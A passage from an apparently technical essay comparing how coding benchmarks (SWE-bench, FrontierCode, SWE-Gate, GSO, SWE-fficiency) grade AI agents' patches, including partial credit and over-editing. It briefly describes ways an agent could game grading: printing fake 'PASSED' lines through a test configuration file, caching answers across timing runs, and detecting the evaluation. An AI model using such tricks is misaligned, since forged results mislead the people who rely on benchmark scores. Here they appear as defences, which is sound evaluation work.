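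METR's data can't show whether patches were refused because they were bad or because reviewers were inconsistent, since only one maintainer read each patch. METR divided the scikit-learn patches at random between two maintainers, and the other projects had one each. At one extreme, 15 of the patches could be so far below standard that any maintainer would refuse them. At the other, every patch could have the same 68% chance of being accepted by any reader. Two readers would then agree only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), and a majority vote of three would still refuse about a quarter of the patches. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. In the study of 189 patches that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers all agreed on fewer than two thirds, and they were judging correctness, which should be easier to agree on than quality.

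How much disagreement between maintainers hurts a benchmark depends on how the benchmark uses the reference patch. A maintainer who dislikes the structure of a fix can still agree that it returns the right output, so tests that check the output may be fair. Disagreement affects diff similarity more, because that metric also rewards an agent for copying the parts of the patch that a second maintainer asked to change.

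### FrontierCode's tasks and rubrics

Having a maintainer read every patch is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes Cognition's alternative, in which maintainers define in advance what they would merge. More than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects built 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainers chose the tasks by hand. Some combine a chain of pull requests, and others start from a freeform request, so a task may not correspond to a single merged change. The prompt has a description about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, followed by the project's general rules for tests and style. The agent must work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

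Six kinds of check grade the result:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | runs the benchmark's own tests on the patch |
| Correct behaviour where solutions vary a lot | a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together |
| Existing behaviour, build and style | runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's tests | runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
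| Scope | limits the files and the number of lines that the patch may change, sometimes with a model's opinion |
| Code quality | a judge model reads the diff against a written criterion |

Adapting the tests would help Patch A in the `page_number` task. T3 imports the helper `_to_page`, which Patch A doesn't have, and a model could rewrite T3 to call `page_number` instead. But a model allowed to edit the code under test may accidentally fix a fault in it.

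Checking that the agent's own tests fail on the broken code is easy and rather clever. A test that passes on that code can't have detected the bug. But a test that always fails would satisfy this check, so the check is only useful if the same tests also have to pass on the patched code.

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or an ordinary quality criterion. Failing any blocker reduces the whole score to zero. Otherwise the score is the weighted share of criteria met, as with the model-written rubrics. Patch B scored 0.7 for `page_number` under a model-written rubric, although the page still crashed on "x". It would score zero if the criterion about non-numeric text were a blocker, so the choice of blockers can matter much more than the weights.

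Blockers also magnify grading mistakes. Suppose each blocker has a 3% chance of wrongly failing a good patch, independently of the others. With five blockers, 14% of good patches would score zero, and with seven, 19% would. Lu and colleagues run each model five times per task and average the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct for a blocker that is wrong every time.

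### A blocker that behaviour can't reveal

Lu and colleagues publish one task in detail. A C++ program prints warnings in many places, and the agent must add a function `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for all of them. Some warnings run over several lines. With the messages shortened, these are the two ways of handling them:

```cpp
// what a blocker requires
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

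// what Claude Opus 4.8 kept writing
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same place, so testing the output can't distinguish them. The issue is a blocker because somebody may later change where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, and the second line would then go to the wrong place. The objection is sensible, and the prompt does ask for the function to be used for every warning message. A maintainer would probably leave a one-line comment, and the contributor would fix it in a few minutes, but the benchmark gives the patch a zero, the same score as a patch that does nothing.

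### Checks on the rubrics, and the 81% claim

Each task's author looks for false acceptances by playing a lazy or dishonest programmer who tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author looks for false rejections by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference and checking whether it passes. Devin also looks for ways to cheat the rubric. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out in the right order. An experienced task builder and a Cognition researcher review the result, and the researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

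Cognition reports that these measures led to 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but it defines that figure inconsistently in its announcement. In one place it is a lower rate of false positives (false acceptances) than SWE-bench Pro's. In another it is a reduction in misclassifications, which include false rejections, compared with "other leading benchmarks". Cognition describes the method there only as an analysis of agents' trajectories, the records of what they did on each task, and doesn't explain who decided which verdicts were wrong.

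SWE-bench Pro is also an easy benchmark to improve on, since a month later OpenAI judged about 30% of its tasks broken. The error rate left after an 81% reduction depends on the starting rate. Datacurve, using a judge model, estimated false acceptances on SWE-bench Pro at 8.5% of patches, which would fall to 1.6%. Yao and colleagues found 29.2% of passing patches wrong, which would fall to 5.5%. FrontierCode's thorough checks are probably a real improvement, but the 81% figure deserves little weight until someone outside Cognition can reproduce it.

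### Scores from June to October 2026

The original benchmark has three sets of tasks: Diamond (the 50 hardest), Main (the 100 hardest), and Extended (all 150). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 reports only Main and Extended, and gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online. Cognition then released version 2.0 with a broader range of larger tasks.

| Date | Version and set | Best score | Model |
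|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2026 | 1.0 Diamond | 13.4% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 8 June 2026 | 1.0 Main | 34.3% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 8 June 2026 | 1.0 Extended | 51.8% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 27 October 2026 | 1.1 Main | 54.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 27 October 2026 | 2.0 | 45.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an undated customer story about Cognition, gives a later score of about 30% for Claude Fable 5 on the hardest set. All the scores in the table are for each model's best reasoning effort, which slightly inflates them.

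Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, so it is grading its competitors. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises a score of 50.0% for SWE-2 on 1.1 Main, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1, or one task in a set of 100. On the new version, reported in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), SWE-2 drops from third of eight models to sixth, with 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 loses only nine points. A company bending the benchmark towards its own product would be unlikely to publish that result. Outsiders still can't inspect the rubrics, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them.

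In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. People who spend a week on one task therefore seldom leave the merged change as it was. Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle edge cases that the merged code had missed, and that in one task an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. Some of the differences may have other causes, such as a change in the task's scope, so the 80% is not a rate of faulty merges.

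Version 2.0 also has 43% more blockers, many of them for what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent should infer from the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both, as most maintainers would want. But these criteria come close to the tests of unstated behaviour that OpenAI counted as a flaw in sympy-18199. The difference is whether a careful reader of the code could have inferred the requirement, and for FrontierCode the maintainer who wrote the task decides that.

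### Turning review comments into tests

Maintainers' comments on pull requests are already a large record of what they ask for. One contributor to Pydantic, a data validation library, added a way to leave extra fields out of the output. The first version worked and would have passed a test of the new feature. But a reviewer pointed out that it changed a public format, which would break other people's code, and suggested an additional parameter instead.

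He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, published in September, built 303 tasks around requests like this one. A language model extracts the requests from review comments on merged pull requests, and a filter discards those about naming, formatting, documentation or anything else that a test can't check. An agent then looks for a suitable place in another project, plants a bug there, and writes two sets of tests. The functional tests check that the bug is gone, and the constraint tests check the reviewer's requirement. Each task also needs two sample repairs:

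| Version of the code | Functional tests | Constraint tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the planted bug | fail | not used |
| Repair that ignores the reviewer's requirement | pass | fail |
| Repair that meets it | pass | pass |

In one task, a function that exports tables silently accepts a type of data it can't handle. The functional test requires an error, and the constraint test requires the error message to name the type. The prompt includes that requirement, so the constraint test is fair, unlike the requirement for a 20-word warning in scikit-learn-14520.

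He and colleagues tried four models, once per task. Across all four, 644 patches passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) failed the constraint tests, although the agents had been told about the constraint. They then repeated the experiment without telling them:

| Model | Passing patches that met the constraint, when told | When not told | Tasks with functional tests passed, when told | When not told |
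|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 54.6% | 74.9% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.4% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.2% | 50.7% | 61.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.4% | 20.8% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

By these percentages, about half of all passing patches met a requirement that the agents had never seen. Maintainers' requests are evidently not arbitrary, and a good programmer can anticipate many of them. Telling the agents about the requirement helped them meet it but lowered the share of bugs they fixed, perhaps because it distracted them from fixing the bug. The three stronger models did worst when a fix had to cover more than the reported case or include cleanup, with 46% to 63% of passing patches meeting those constraints. They did better at keeping a missing value distinct from an empty one (74% to 82%).

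The 34.3% doesn't estimate how many passing patches real maintainers would refuse, because *SWE-Gate* kept a task only if a natural repair could pass the functional tests and still break the constraint, which makes violations more likely. The constraint also came from a review in another project, so the maintainers of the project with the planted bug never asked for it. And the filter removes naming and style, which made up a good part of what METR's reviewers complained about. In return, *SWE-Gate* gives the same verdict every time, without a judge model.

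### Local standards and the price of expertise

A maintainer's rubric is authoritative only for that maintainer's project. The maintainers of another C++ project might not care how a two-line warning reaches the screen, so failing the `LOG_WARNING()` task doesn't show that an agent writes bad code in general. FrontierCode reduces this problem by putting each project's written rules in the prompt and by drawing on 36 projects, so no single maintainer's taste dominates. METR's comparison of GPT-5 with the Anthropic models is more vulnerable to the problem because it depends on the taste of four people.

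Expert time also limits how large such a benchmark can be. At 40 hours each, 150 tasks take at least 6,000 hours. Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours repairing the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, about half an hour per task. On FrontierCode's Diamond set, one task with a mistaken blocker can lower a good agent's score by two points. Each leaked task takes another week of a maintainer's time to replace.

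Despite the 40 hours, a rubric may still describe its author's own solution. The author has to write a valid alternative and check that it passes, which is more than most benchmarks require. But the author has usually settled on one design by then, and an alternative from the same person will tend to share its assumptions. The checking program that rejected every correct fix for django-11734 had also accepted its author's own attempt. Cognition's researchers provide a few independent solutions by solving some of the tasks themselves, but they don't maintain the projects. A second maintainer of the same project could solve each task without seeing the rubric and then review the first maintainer's solution blind, as METR's reviewers did. If the second maintainer's solution failed a blocker, the two would have to decide whether the project needs what that blocker requires.

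## Giving credit for partial fixes

On SWE-bench, a patch that meets every requirement but one gets the same score as a patch that does nothing. In sympy-18199, for example, an agent scores zero if it fixes the described bug but not the two other issues that the tests cover.

### The "partial" label in SWE-bench's code

SWE-bench's grading code labels a patch "partial" if it passes every pass-to-pass test but only some of the fail-to-pass tests. The label doesn't affect the score, and the final report on a run includes counts of resolved tasks, unresolved tasks, empty patches and errors, but not partial fixes.

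The label wouldn't be much use to a leaderboard, because a patch can earn it only on a task with at least two fail-to-pass tests, and only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have that many. The label also misses some patches that are nearly finished. A patch that passes all the fail-to-pass tests but breaks one of 51 pass-to-pass tests gets a "no", just like a patch with no effect.

The code saves the result of every task test, so anyone with the files can calculate a finer score. A comment in the code mentions "extra credit" for a patch that passes a test the reference patch fails, but normal grading doesn't calculate it.

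### The share of tests passed

The simplest way to give partial credit is to score a patch by the share of task tests it passes. This table shows that score for the `page_number` task. In the last column, the developer has moved the import of `_to_page` from inside T3 to the top of the test file.

| Patch | All task tests | Fail-to-pass tests only | All task tests, import at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
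| No change | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0/4 |
| A: valid alternative | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0/4 |
| B: partial fix | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0/4 |
| C: extra change | 4/4 | 3/3 | 4/4 |

Patch A is correct, but its score of 3/4 suggests that a quarter of the work is missing. Patch B scores 2/4, and the scores don't show that A failed only a strict test while B still crashes on "x".

When the import is at the top of the file, both patches' scores drop to zero, because Python can't load the file without the helper. The import of `get_annotation` in pylint-4551 has the same effect.

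Including the pass-to-pass tests inflates the score. SWE-bench tasks have a median of one fail-to-pass test and a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests. On a task with those counts, a patch that does nothing would score 51/52, or 98%. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests avoids this, but then the score is 0 or 1 for most tasks and no longer shows whether the patch broke anything.

The share of tests passed also depends on how the developer divided the checks into tests. If the developer had tried ten different words instead of just "x", each in its own test, Patch B would pass 2 of 13 tests, or 15%. With ten ordinary numbers instead, it would pass 11 of 13, or 85%. Gerek and colleagues raise the same objection and add that SWE-bench does not weight tests by the importance of what they check.

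A benchmark's author could group the tests by requirement, weight each requirement and remove the strict tests. The result would be a rubric that uses tests in place of a judge model. This would be an improvement, but somebody would have to do it by hand for every task.

### Rubric scores of failing patches

Rubric scores can take many values between 0 and 1, and Raghavendra and colleagues interpret their wide spread among failing patches as a sign that they can detect partial progress. Gerek and colleagues compared rubric scores with individual test results for the 3,606 failing patches in their study of fifteen systems on SWE-bench Verified:

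| What the failing patch did | Average rubric score |
|---|---|
| Passed no fail-to-pass test | 0.474 |
| Passed some of them | 0.719 |
| Passed all of them but broke a pass-to-pass test | 0.684 |

The patches that made measurable progress clearly score higher than those that made none. The order of the last two groups is less informative, because the gap is small and it isn't obvious which kind of patch is better.

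The first group contains 2,999 of the 3,606 patches, so the tests can't check differences in rubric score among five sixths of the failures. Some of these patches may be nearly finished. If a task has only one fail-to-pass test, a patch with one small mistake is in the same group as a useless one.

Failing patches from stronger systems are more often partial fixes. The last two groups make up 3.8% of failures (about 13 of 345 patches) for the weakest system, which resolved 25.2% of the tasks it attempted, and 29.8% (about 31 of 104) for the strongest, which resolved 79.2%. Giving half a mark for each of these patches would add 1.4 points to the weakest system's score and 3.1 to the strongest's. The average gain across all fifteen systems would be about 4 points, so systems in the middle would gain the most.

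Gerek and colleagues also ranked the systems by the average rubric score of their failing patches alone. This ranking nearly matched the one by tasks resolved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968 (1 means the same order). The match isn't due to strong systems failing on different tasks from weak ones, since the correlation was still 0.950 when the researchers compared only failures on the same task, and 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed.

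For the strongest system, failing patches scored only 0.062 below passing ones on average, compared with 0.480 for the weakest. One explanation is that a strong system's failures are closer to a finished fix. Correct patches that strict tests rejected also make up a larger share of a strong system's failures, which would narrow the gap too. The nine failing patches for django-16667 with perfect rubric scores are examples. Strong systems may also write wrong code that looks more convincing to a judge model that can't run it.

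Nobody ranked the failing patches, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Gerek and colleagues suggest asking people which of several patches is closest to a finished solution. That would test the order of the scores, but not whether a patch scoring 0.8 is twice as complete as one scoring 0.4. The maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) made rough judgments of this kind, but few of the patches they reviewed had failed the tests.

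Because the two rankings agree closely, scoring the failures also adds little to a leaderboard that already has tests. It is more useful for a company that wants to compare agents on its own code and has no tests to run.

### Matching the developer's speed

Partial credit is easier to define when the task is to make a program faster, because speed can be measured. The developer's commit sets a speed to match, and the agent can use any method to reach it. If the developer cut a calculation from 10 seconds to 2, the speedup is 5x. An agent that cuts it to 5 seconds has partially succeeded, with a speedup of 2x.

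*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses 102 such tasks but gives no partial credit. A patch succeeds if the program's output is still correct and it runs at least 95% as fast as the developer's version. When a task has several speed tests, *GSO* combines the speedups with a harmonic mean, which a single huge gain can't dominate. For example, if a patch makes one test ten times slower and another a thousand times faster, the geometric mean of the speedups is 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2.

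Claude 4, the best model in the original experiments, kept the program correct on 70% of the tasks but reached the threshold of 95% of the developer's speed on fewer than 5%. Its other correct patches scored zero, whether they gave no speedup or almost enough to pass.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, do give partial credit on their 498 tasks:

```
ratio = agent's speedup / developer's speedup
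score = n / (1/ratio₁ + 1/ratio₂ + ... + 1/ratioₙ)

n = number of tasks
any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001
```

If the developer's speedup is 5 and the agent's is 1.2, the ratio is 0.24. An agent that beats the developer scores above 1. Ma and colleagues chose this ratio over the percentage of tasks solved because that percentage stays near zero for weak agents and near 100% for strong ones, which makes agents in either group hard to compare.

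A patch that breaks the project's tests is treated as no change, with a speedup of 1. In the example, its ratio would be 1/5, or 0.2, only slightly below the 0.24 for a small but real speedup. A correct patch that makes the program twice as slow would get 0.1, so it scores lower than a broken one. This is odd, but an agent can easily avoid it by timing its patch before submitting.

SWE-fficiency also avoids most strict tests. Ma and colleagues use only pull requests that leave the project's tests unchanged, so the correctness tests all predate the developer's change and, unlike T3, can't call a helper that the change added. Timing creates new ways to cheat, though, so the grading program rejects patches that store an answer in one timing run and reuse it in the next, or that contain code to detect the evaluation.

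Agents sometimes come close to the developer's speedup with a different kind of optimisation. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 66 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency on which none of ten public submissions had matched the developer. On 32 of them, the best patch used a different kind of optimisation from the developer's, and 11 of these patches achieved 90% to 100% of the developer's speedup. The best patch made the program faster on 65 of the 66 tasks.

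### A few tasks can decide the score

SWE-fficiency's scoring rule weights the worst results very heavily. If an agent matches the developer on 497 of 498 tasks and gets the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the other, its score is 498 / (497 + 1000), or 0.33.

The same effect appears in real scores. Chen and colleagues found that, for the eight submissions on both leaderboards, the ten worst of the 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum in the formula. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for a third of it. The ratio on that task was 0.00134, which is what an agent would get by leaving unchanged a program that the developer had made about 750 times faster.

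Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a minimum ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.001, so that no task could count more than twice as much as one where the agent matches the developer. These are the results for five of the eight submissions, along with their GSO scores:

| Model | GSO: tasks solved | SWE-fficiency: official score | With a minimum of 0.5 | Ratio on the median task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
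| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 |

Claude Opus 4.6 achieves about a sixth of the developers' speedup by the official score, but slightly beats them on its median task. Raising the minimum changed the rank of six of the eight submissions. Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 in particular as the minimum, and it is reasonable for a benchmark to penalize severe failures. But the official score is a poor guide to how close an agent usually gets to the developers' speedup, so the median should appear next to it.

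### Reference patches that are hardly faster

Scoring a patch by the share of the developer's speedup it achieves is meaningful only if the developer's patch is actually faster. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran the reference patches from three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf, three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. According to *SWE-Opt* (2026), SWE-Perf reports whether a patch applies, whether the program still works and how much faster it runs.

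| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference patch faster than the old code in all 12 runs | Reference patch meets the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Each benchmark's "own rule" is the condition its makers used to select tasks. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on each selected test, or slightly less for tasks with few tests. SWE-fficiency requires a gain of more than twice the standard deviation of the timings. SWE-Perf requires a gain of more than 5% that a statistical test supports.

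Meeting the rule in all 12 runs is a demanding standard. A reference patch with an independent 95% chance of meeting it in each run would succeed in all 12 only 54% of the time. This may explain part of GSO's low figure, since 91 of its 102 reference patches were always faster than the old code. SWE-Perf has a more serious problem: about two thirds of its reference patches failed even the basic test of always being faster than the old code.

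The timings for SWE-Perf were steadier than those for the other two benchmarks, so the failures are due to the small size of the gains and not to noise alone. The −0.03% is SWE-Perf's own cautious estimate, which counts only statistically supported gains, so the raw gain may be somewhat larger. Still, if an agent achieves half of a gain that small, nobody can distinguish it from chance.

The likely cause is the choice of tests. SWE-Perf times the project's existing unit tests, which developers wrote to check whether the code works, and *SWE-Opt* criticises it for this. Such a test may spend most of its time on code the developer never changed. SWE-fficiency instead uses a separate program for each task, which people wrote to exercise the slow code.

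### The case for a binary mark

A half-fixed bug may be worth nothing to the user who reported it. If someone's page crashes on "x", Patch B doesn't help them, even though its rubric score is 0.7. The astropy-8707 patch with the stray line scored 0.943, but nobody could use it either. A patch that fixes the reported bug and breaks something else can leave the project worse off than no patch, yet such patches averaged 0.684.

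Very different agents can also get the same average partial score. Suppose one agent half-finishes 100 tasks, and another finishes 50 and doesn't attempt the rest. Both average 50%, but the second has closed 50 issues, while the first has closed none and left a maintainer with 100 patches to complete.

But some partial fixes are useful. In sympy-18199, a patch that restores the missing zero fully fixes the problem reported in the issue, even if it fails the tests for the other two issues. Doubling a program's speed is useful even if the developer made it five times as fast, so GSO's score of zero for such a patch is a poor measure of its value. Partial credit also helps in training, as SWE-RL's failed trial of exact-match rewards showed.

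For bug fixes, I would keep the share of tasks resolved as the main score and publish the test results for unresolved tasks next to it. The strongest system in Gerek and colleagues' study would then be reported as resolving 396 tasks, passing some or all of the fail-to-pass tests on about 31 others, and passing none on about 73. SWE-bench's code already saves everything needed for this. For speed improvements, half the gain is often worth about half as much, so the ratio of the system's speedup to the developer's is a better main score, provided the reference patch is reliably faster and a handful of tasks can't decide the result.

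## Measuring changes nobody asked for

A patch can also do more than the task needs. Patch C fixes `page_number` but also rewrites `page_title`, so a maintainer has to read ten extra lines before merging it. None of the three ways of grading measures such changes well.

Tests don't detect an extra change unless it breaks something they check. The grading script resets some test files, so edits to those have no effect on the verdict, but edits to other test files remain. According to a comment in SWE-bench's grading code, a patch can use a test configuration file to print its own "PASSED" lines, so the code throws out a run if the log shows no failures but the test command reported a failure.

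Diff similarity lowers the score for any addition, good or bad. Suppose an agent copies the reference patch and adds ten lines of useful tests. That patch scores 14/24, or 0.58, the same as Patch C.

A rubric lowers the score for an extra change only if one of its criteria covers that change. Patch C lost 0.2 on the criterion "nothing unrelated changes" and would have scored 1 without it. FrontierCode has scope checks to catch such changes, but the integrity criteria in model-written rubrics barely separate good patches from bad ones.

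### Bugs with a known smallest repair

Extra changes are easiest to measure when the researcher inserts the bug. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short Python functions with tests from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and put one or two small bugs in each. A typical bug is `<` in place of `<=`, or an index that is off by one. Undoing the bug is meant to be the smallest repair. Half of the tasks need a change to a single token, and none needs changes to more than two lines.

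They measure how far a passing repair goes beyond that:

```
excess edit distance = d(m, b) − d(g, b)

b = the function with the bug
g = the smallest repair
m = the model's repair
d(x, y) = token edit distance between x and y, divided by the length of the longer one
```

For example, if a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong, the smallest repair has a distance of 1/100. A model that corrects the token and adds 25 more has a distance of 26/125, so its excess is about 0.20, which is close to the average for the models in the study.

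Some repairs change much more code than necessary. In one task, correcting a single line is enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60 to validate the input, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Among the models that passed every time on this function, each model's median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

Zhu and colleagues then added a clause to the prompt that asks the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess over 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and slightly more repairs passed the tests:

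| Model, at its highest reasoning setting | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the clause | Passed, plain request | Passed, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Average of all 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

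The plain request may slightly exaggerate the problem, because it asks the model to "fix and complete" the function, and some models may take "complete" as an invitation to add things. But the models differ widely on the same request, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which also plants bugs in working programs, scores the precision of a model's edits. None of the leading models it tested exceeded 72%, even when told to make minimal changes.

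### Valid alternatives again

Excess edit distance matches developers' judgments of how easy a repair is to review. Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, and in 95% of the pairs with a clear majority, the majority favored the repair with the smaller excess.

A large excess doesn't prove that a repair contains unneeded code. One annotator inspected 100 passing repairs with a large excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 fixed the bug in a different but valid way, and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 17 of 96 (about 18%) were valid alternatives. This was one person's judgment, and valid alternatives are probably more common among repairs with a smaller excess.

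Undoing a planted bug isn't always the smallest repair. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to imitate minimal repairs and tested it on new kinds of bugs. It solved fewer than half of the tasks, but 21% of its correct repairs changed fewer tokens than undoing the planted bug would have. If this can happen in a ten-line function with a planted bug, a developer's patch for a real issue is much less certain to be the smallest possible.

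### Comparing sizes on real pull requests

On a real pull request, nobody knows the smallest repair, and the developer didn't have to find it. Suppose the reference patch for `page_number` replaces the smallest repair in the formula, and we count changed lines instead of tokens. Patch A then has an excess of 5 − 7 = −2, while an agent's patch that copies the developer's unnecessary helper has an excess of zero.

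*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a tool that shortens finished patches. To find training examples, the team had GPT-5.2 judge whether each of 11,821 patches written by developers was already concise. It accepted 4,109, or 35%. GPT-5.2 may have been too strict, but the team also warns that developers' patches are not guaranteed to be minimal and uses them only as a reference point for size.

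For 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified, the team took each patch that resolved its task, divided the number of lines it changed by the number the reference patch changed, and averaged the ratios for each system. On average, all 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more.

A few systems were far above that, including one whose patches averaged more than 150 times the size of the developers' patches. An average of ratios can easily get this high because many reference patches are tiny. If the reference patch changes two lines, an agent that makes the same fix and adds a 20-line test has a ratio of 11. The four systems with average ratios above 11 edited tests or left scripts for reproducing the bug in about four fifths or more of their resolved patches.

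An earlier comparison, *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), found a similar split. Agents that follow a fixed workflow wrote short patches, mostly in one file, while agents that choose their own steps wrote patches up to 40 times larger. One of the latter, SWE-agent, added nearly two new files per patch.

These comparisons are also unfair to agents that write tests. The reference patch leaves out the developer's tests, so the developer gets credit for a short patch, while an agent that adds a test for the same bug appears to have done something extra.

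Luo and colleagues also compared the systems by how they prompt their models. Systems that explicitly prompt for a minimal patch did not produce smaller ones. Their patches changed 209% more lines than the developers' patches, compared with 191% more for the other systems. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but they changed one clause and kept everything else the same, whereas the 28 systems differ in many ways. Some makers may have added the instruction because their systems' patches were too long. The prompt could also matter less in a long session, where an agent revises its work many times.

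### Reverting a patch block by block

Instead of comparing sizes, one can remove part of a patch and see whether anything fails. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, call their version of this Delta Residue Attribution. The three work at Microsoft and applied it to runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI agent that had resolved their tasks:

1. Replay the agent's edits and record which step of the run wrote each line. Drop the run if the result doesn't match the submitted patch.
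2. Split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. Merge two blocks if at most one unchanged line separates them, and treat a new file as one block.
3. Sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
4. Revert one block, leave the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the task tests. If a test fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded. Restore the block and repeat this for the next one.
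5. Trace each unneeded block to the step that wrote it.

The main measure is necessity precision:

```
necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks
```

Patch C has two blocks if the rewrite of `page_title` is in one piece. The new helper and the changed line in `page_number` count as a single block because only one unchanged line separates them.

| Block reverted | T1 | T2 | T3 | P1 | Verdict |
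|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper and changed line in `page_number` | fail | fail | fail | pass | needed |
| Rewrite of `page_title` | pass | pass | pass | pass | unneeded |

Patch C therefore has a necessity precision of 1/2, and the reference patch, which has only the first block, scores 1, although the resolved verdict is the same for both.

This score is sometimes misleading. If `page_title` were next to `page_number` in the file, the rewrite could merge with the fix into one block, and Patch C would score 1. A patch with a single code block always scores 1, and half of the developers' patches have only one. If two blocks each fix the bug on their own, the tests still pass when either one is removed, so both count as unneeded.

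The measure also relies on the tests to define what the task needs. The strict test T3, for example, makes the helper `_to_page` count as needed. Goel and colleagues study only resolved patches, so valid alternatives that a strict test rejects, such as Patch A, get no score.

### Most extra edits on SWE-bench Verified are tests

Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 resolved runs from 18 models, 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE. On Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, which agrees with the figure from the 28 systems. The ratio drops when the comparison leaves out tests and documentation:

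| What the comparison covers | Agent's changed lines / developer's, median model |
|---|---|
| All files | 2.33 |
| All files except tests | 1.09 |
| Code only | 0.86 |

The team counts all unneeded blocks as extra edits, along with all changes to tests, which the benchmark can't grade. Of these extra edits, 61% are to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation and 5% to comments or formatting.

Many of the agents' tests are useful. The team put 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code from 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, including 102 that the task tests missed. The project's existing tests in the same files caught 46%, and the task tests caught 77%. A measure that treats all the agents' tests as clutter would penalise an agent for doing what maintainers ask of human contributors.

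The unneeded code is rarely left over from debugging. The agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while exploring the project, reproducing the bug or testing an idea. They wrote 83% of the blocks as part of the fix itself, so cleaning up temporary scripts and print statements would hardly help.

### The comparison with developers

For code blocks alone, necessity precision on Verified averages 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. By this measure, agents' patches are bigger mostly because of tests and documentation, and their code contains about as little unneeded material as the developers' code.

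But judged by the task tests, 434 of the developers' own 1,317 code blocks (33%) are also unneeded. The benchmark would still count a task as resolved if any one of these blocks were removed from the merged fix. The average of 0.864 looks better because it gives each patch equal weight, and half of the patches have a single block and score 1 automatically.

Most of these blocks change what the program does, though some may only tidy the code. The team had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code with various inputs, then ran the scripts with and without each block. The behaviour changed for 363 of the 432 developer blocks they could check, or 84%. "Unneeded" therefore mostly means that no task test covers the block. An agent that left one of these blocks out might have written a partial fix, and it would still have passed the tests.

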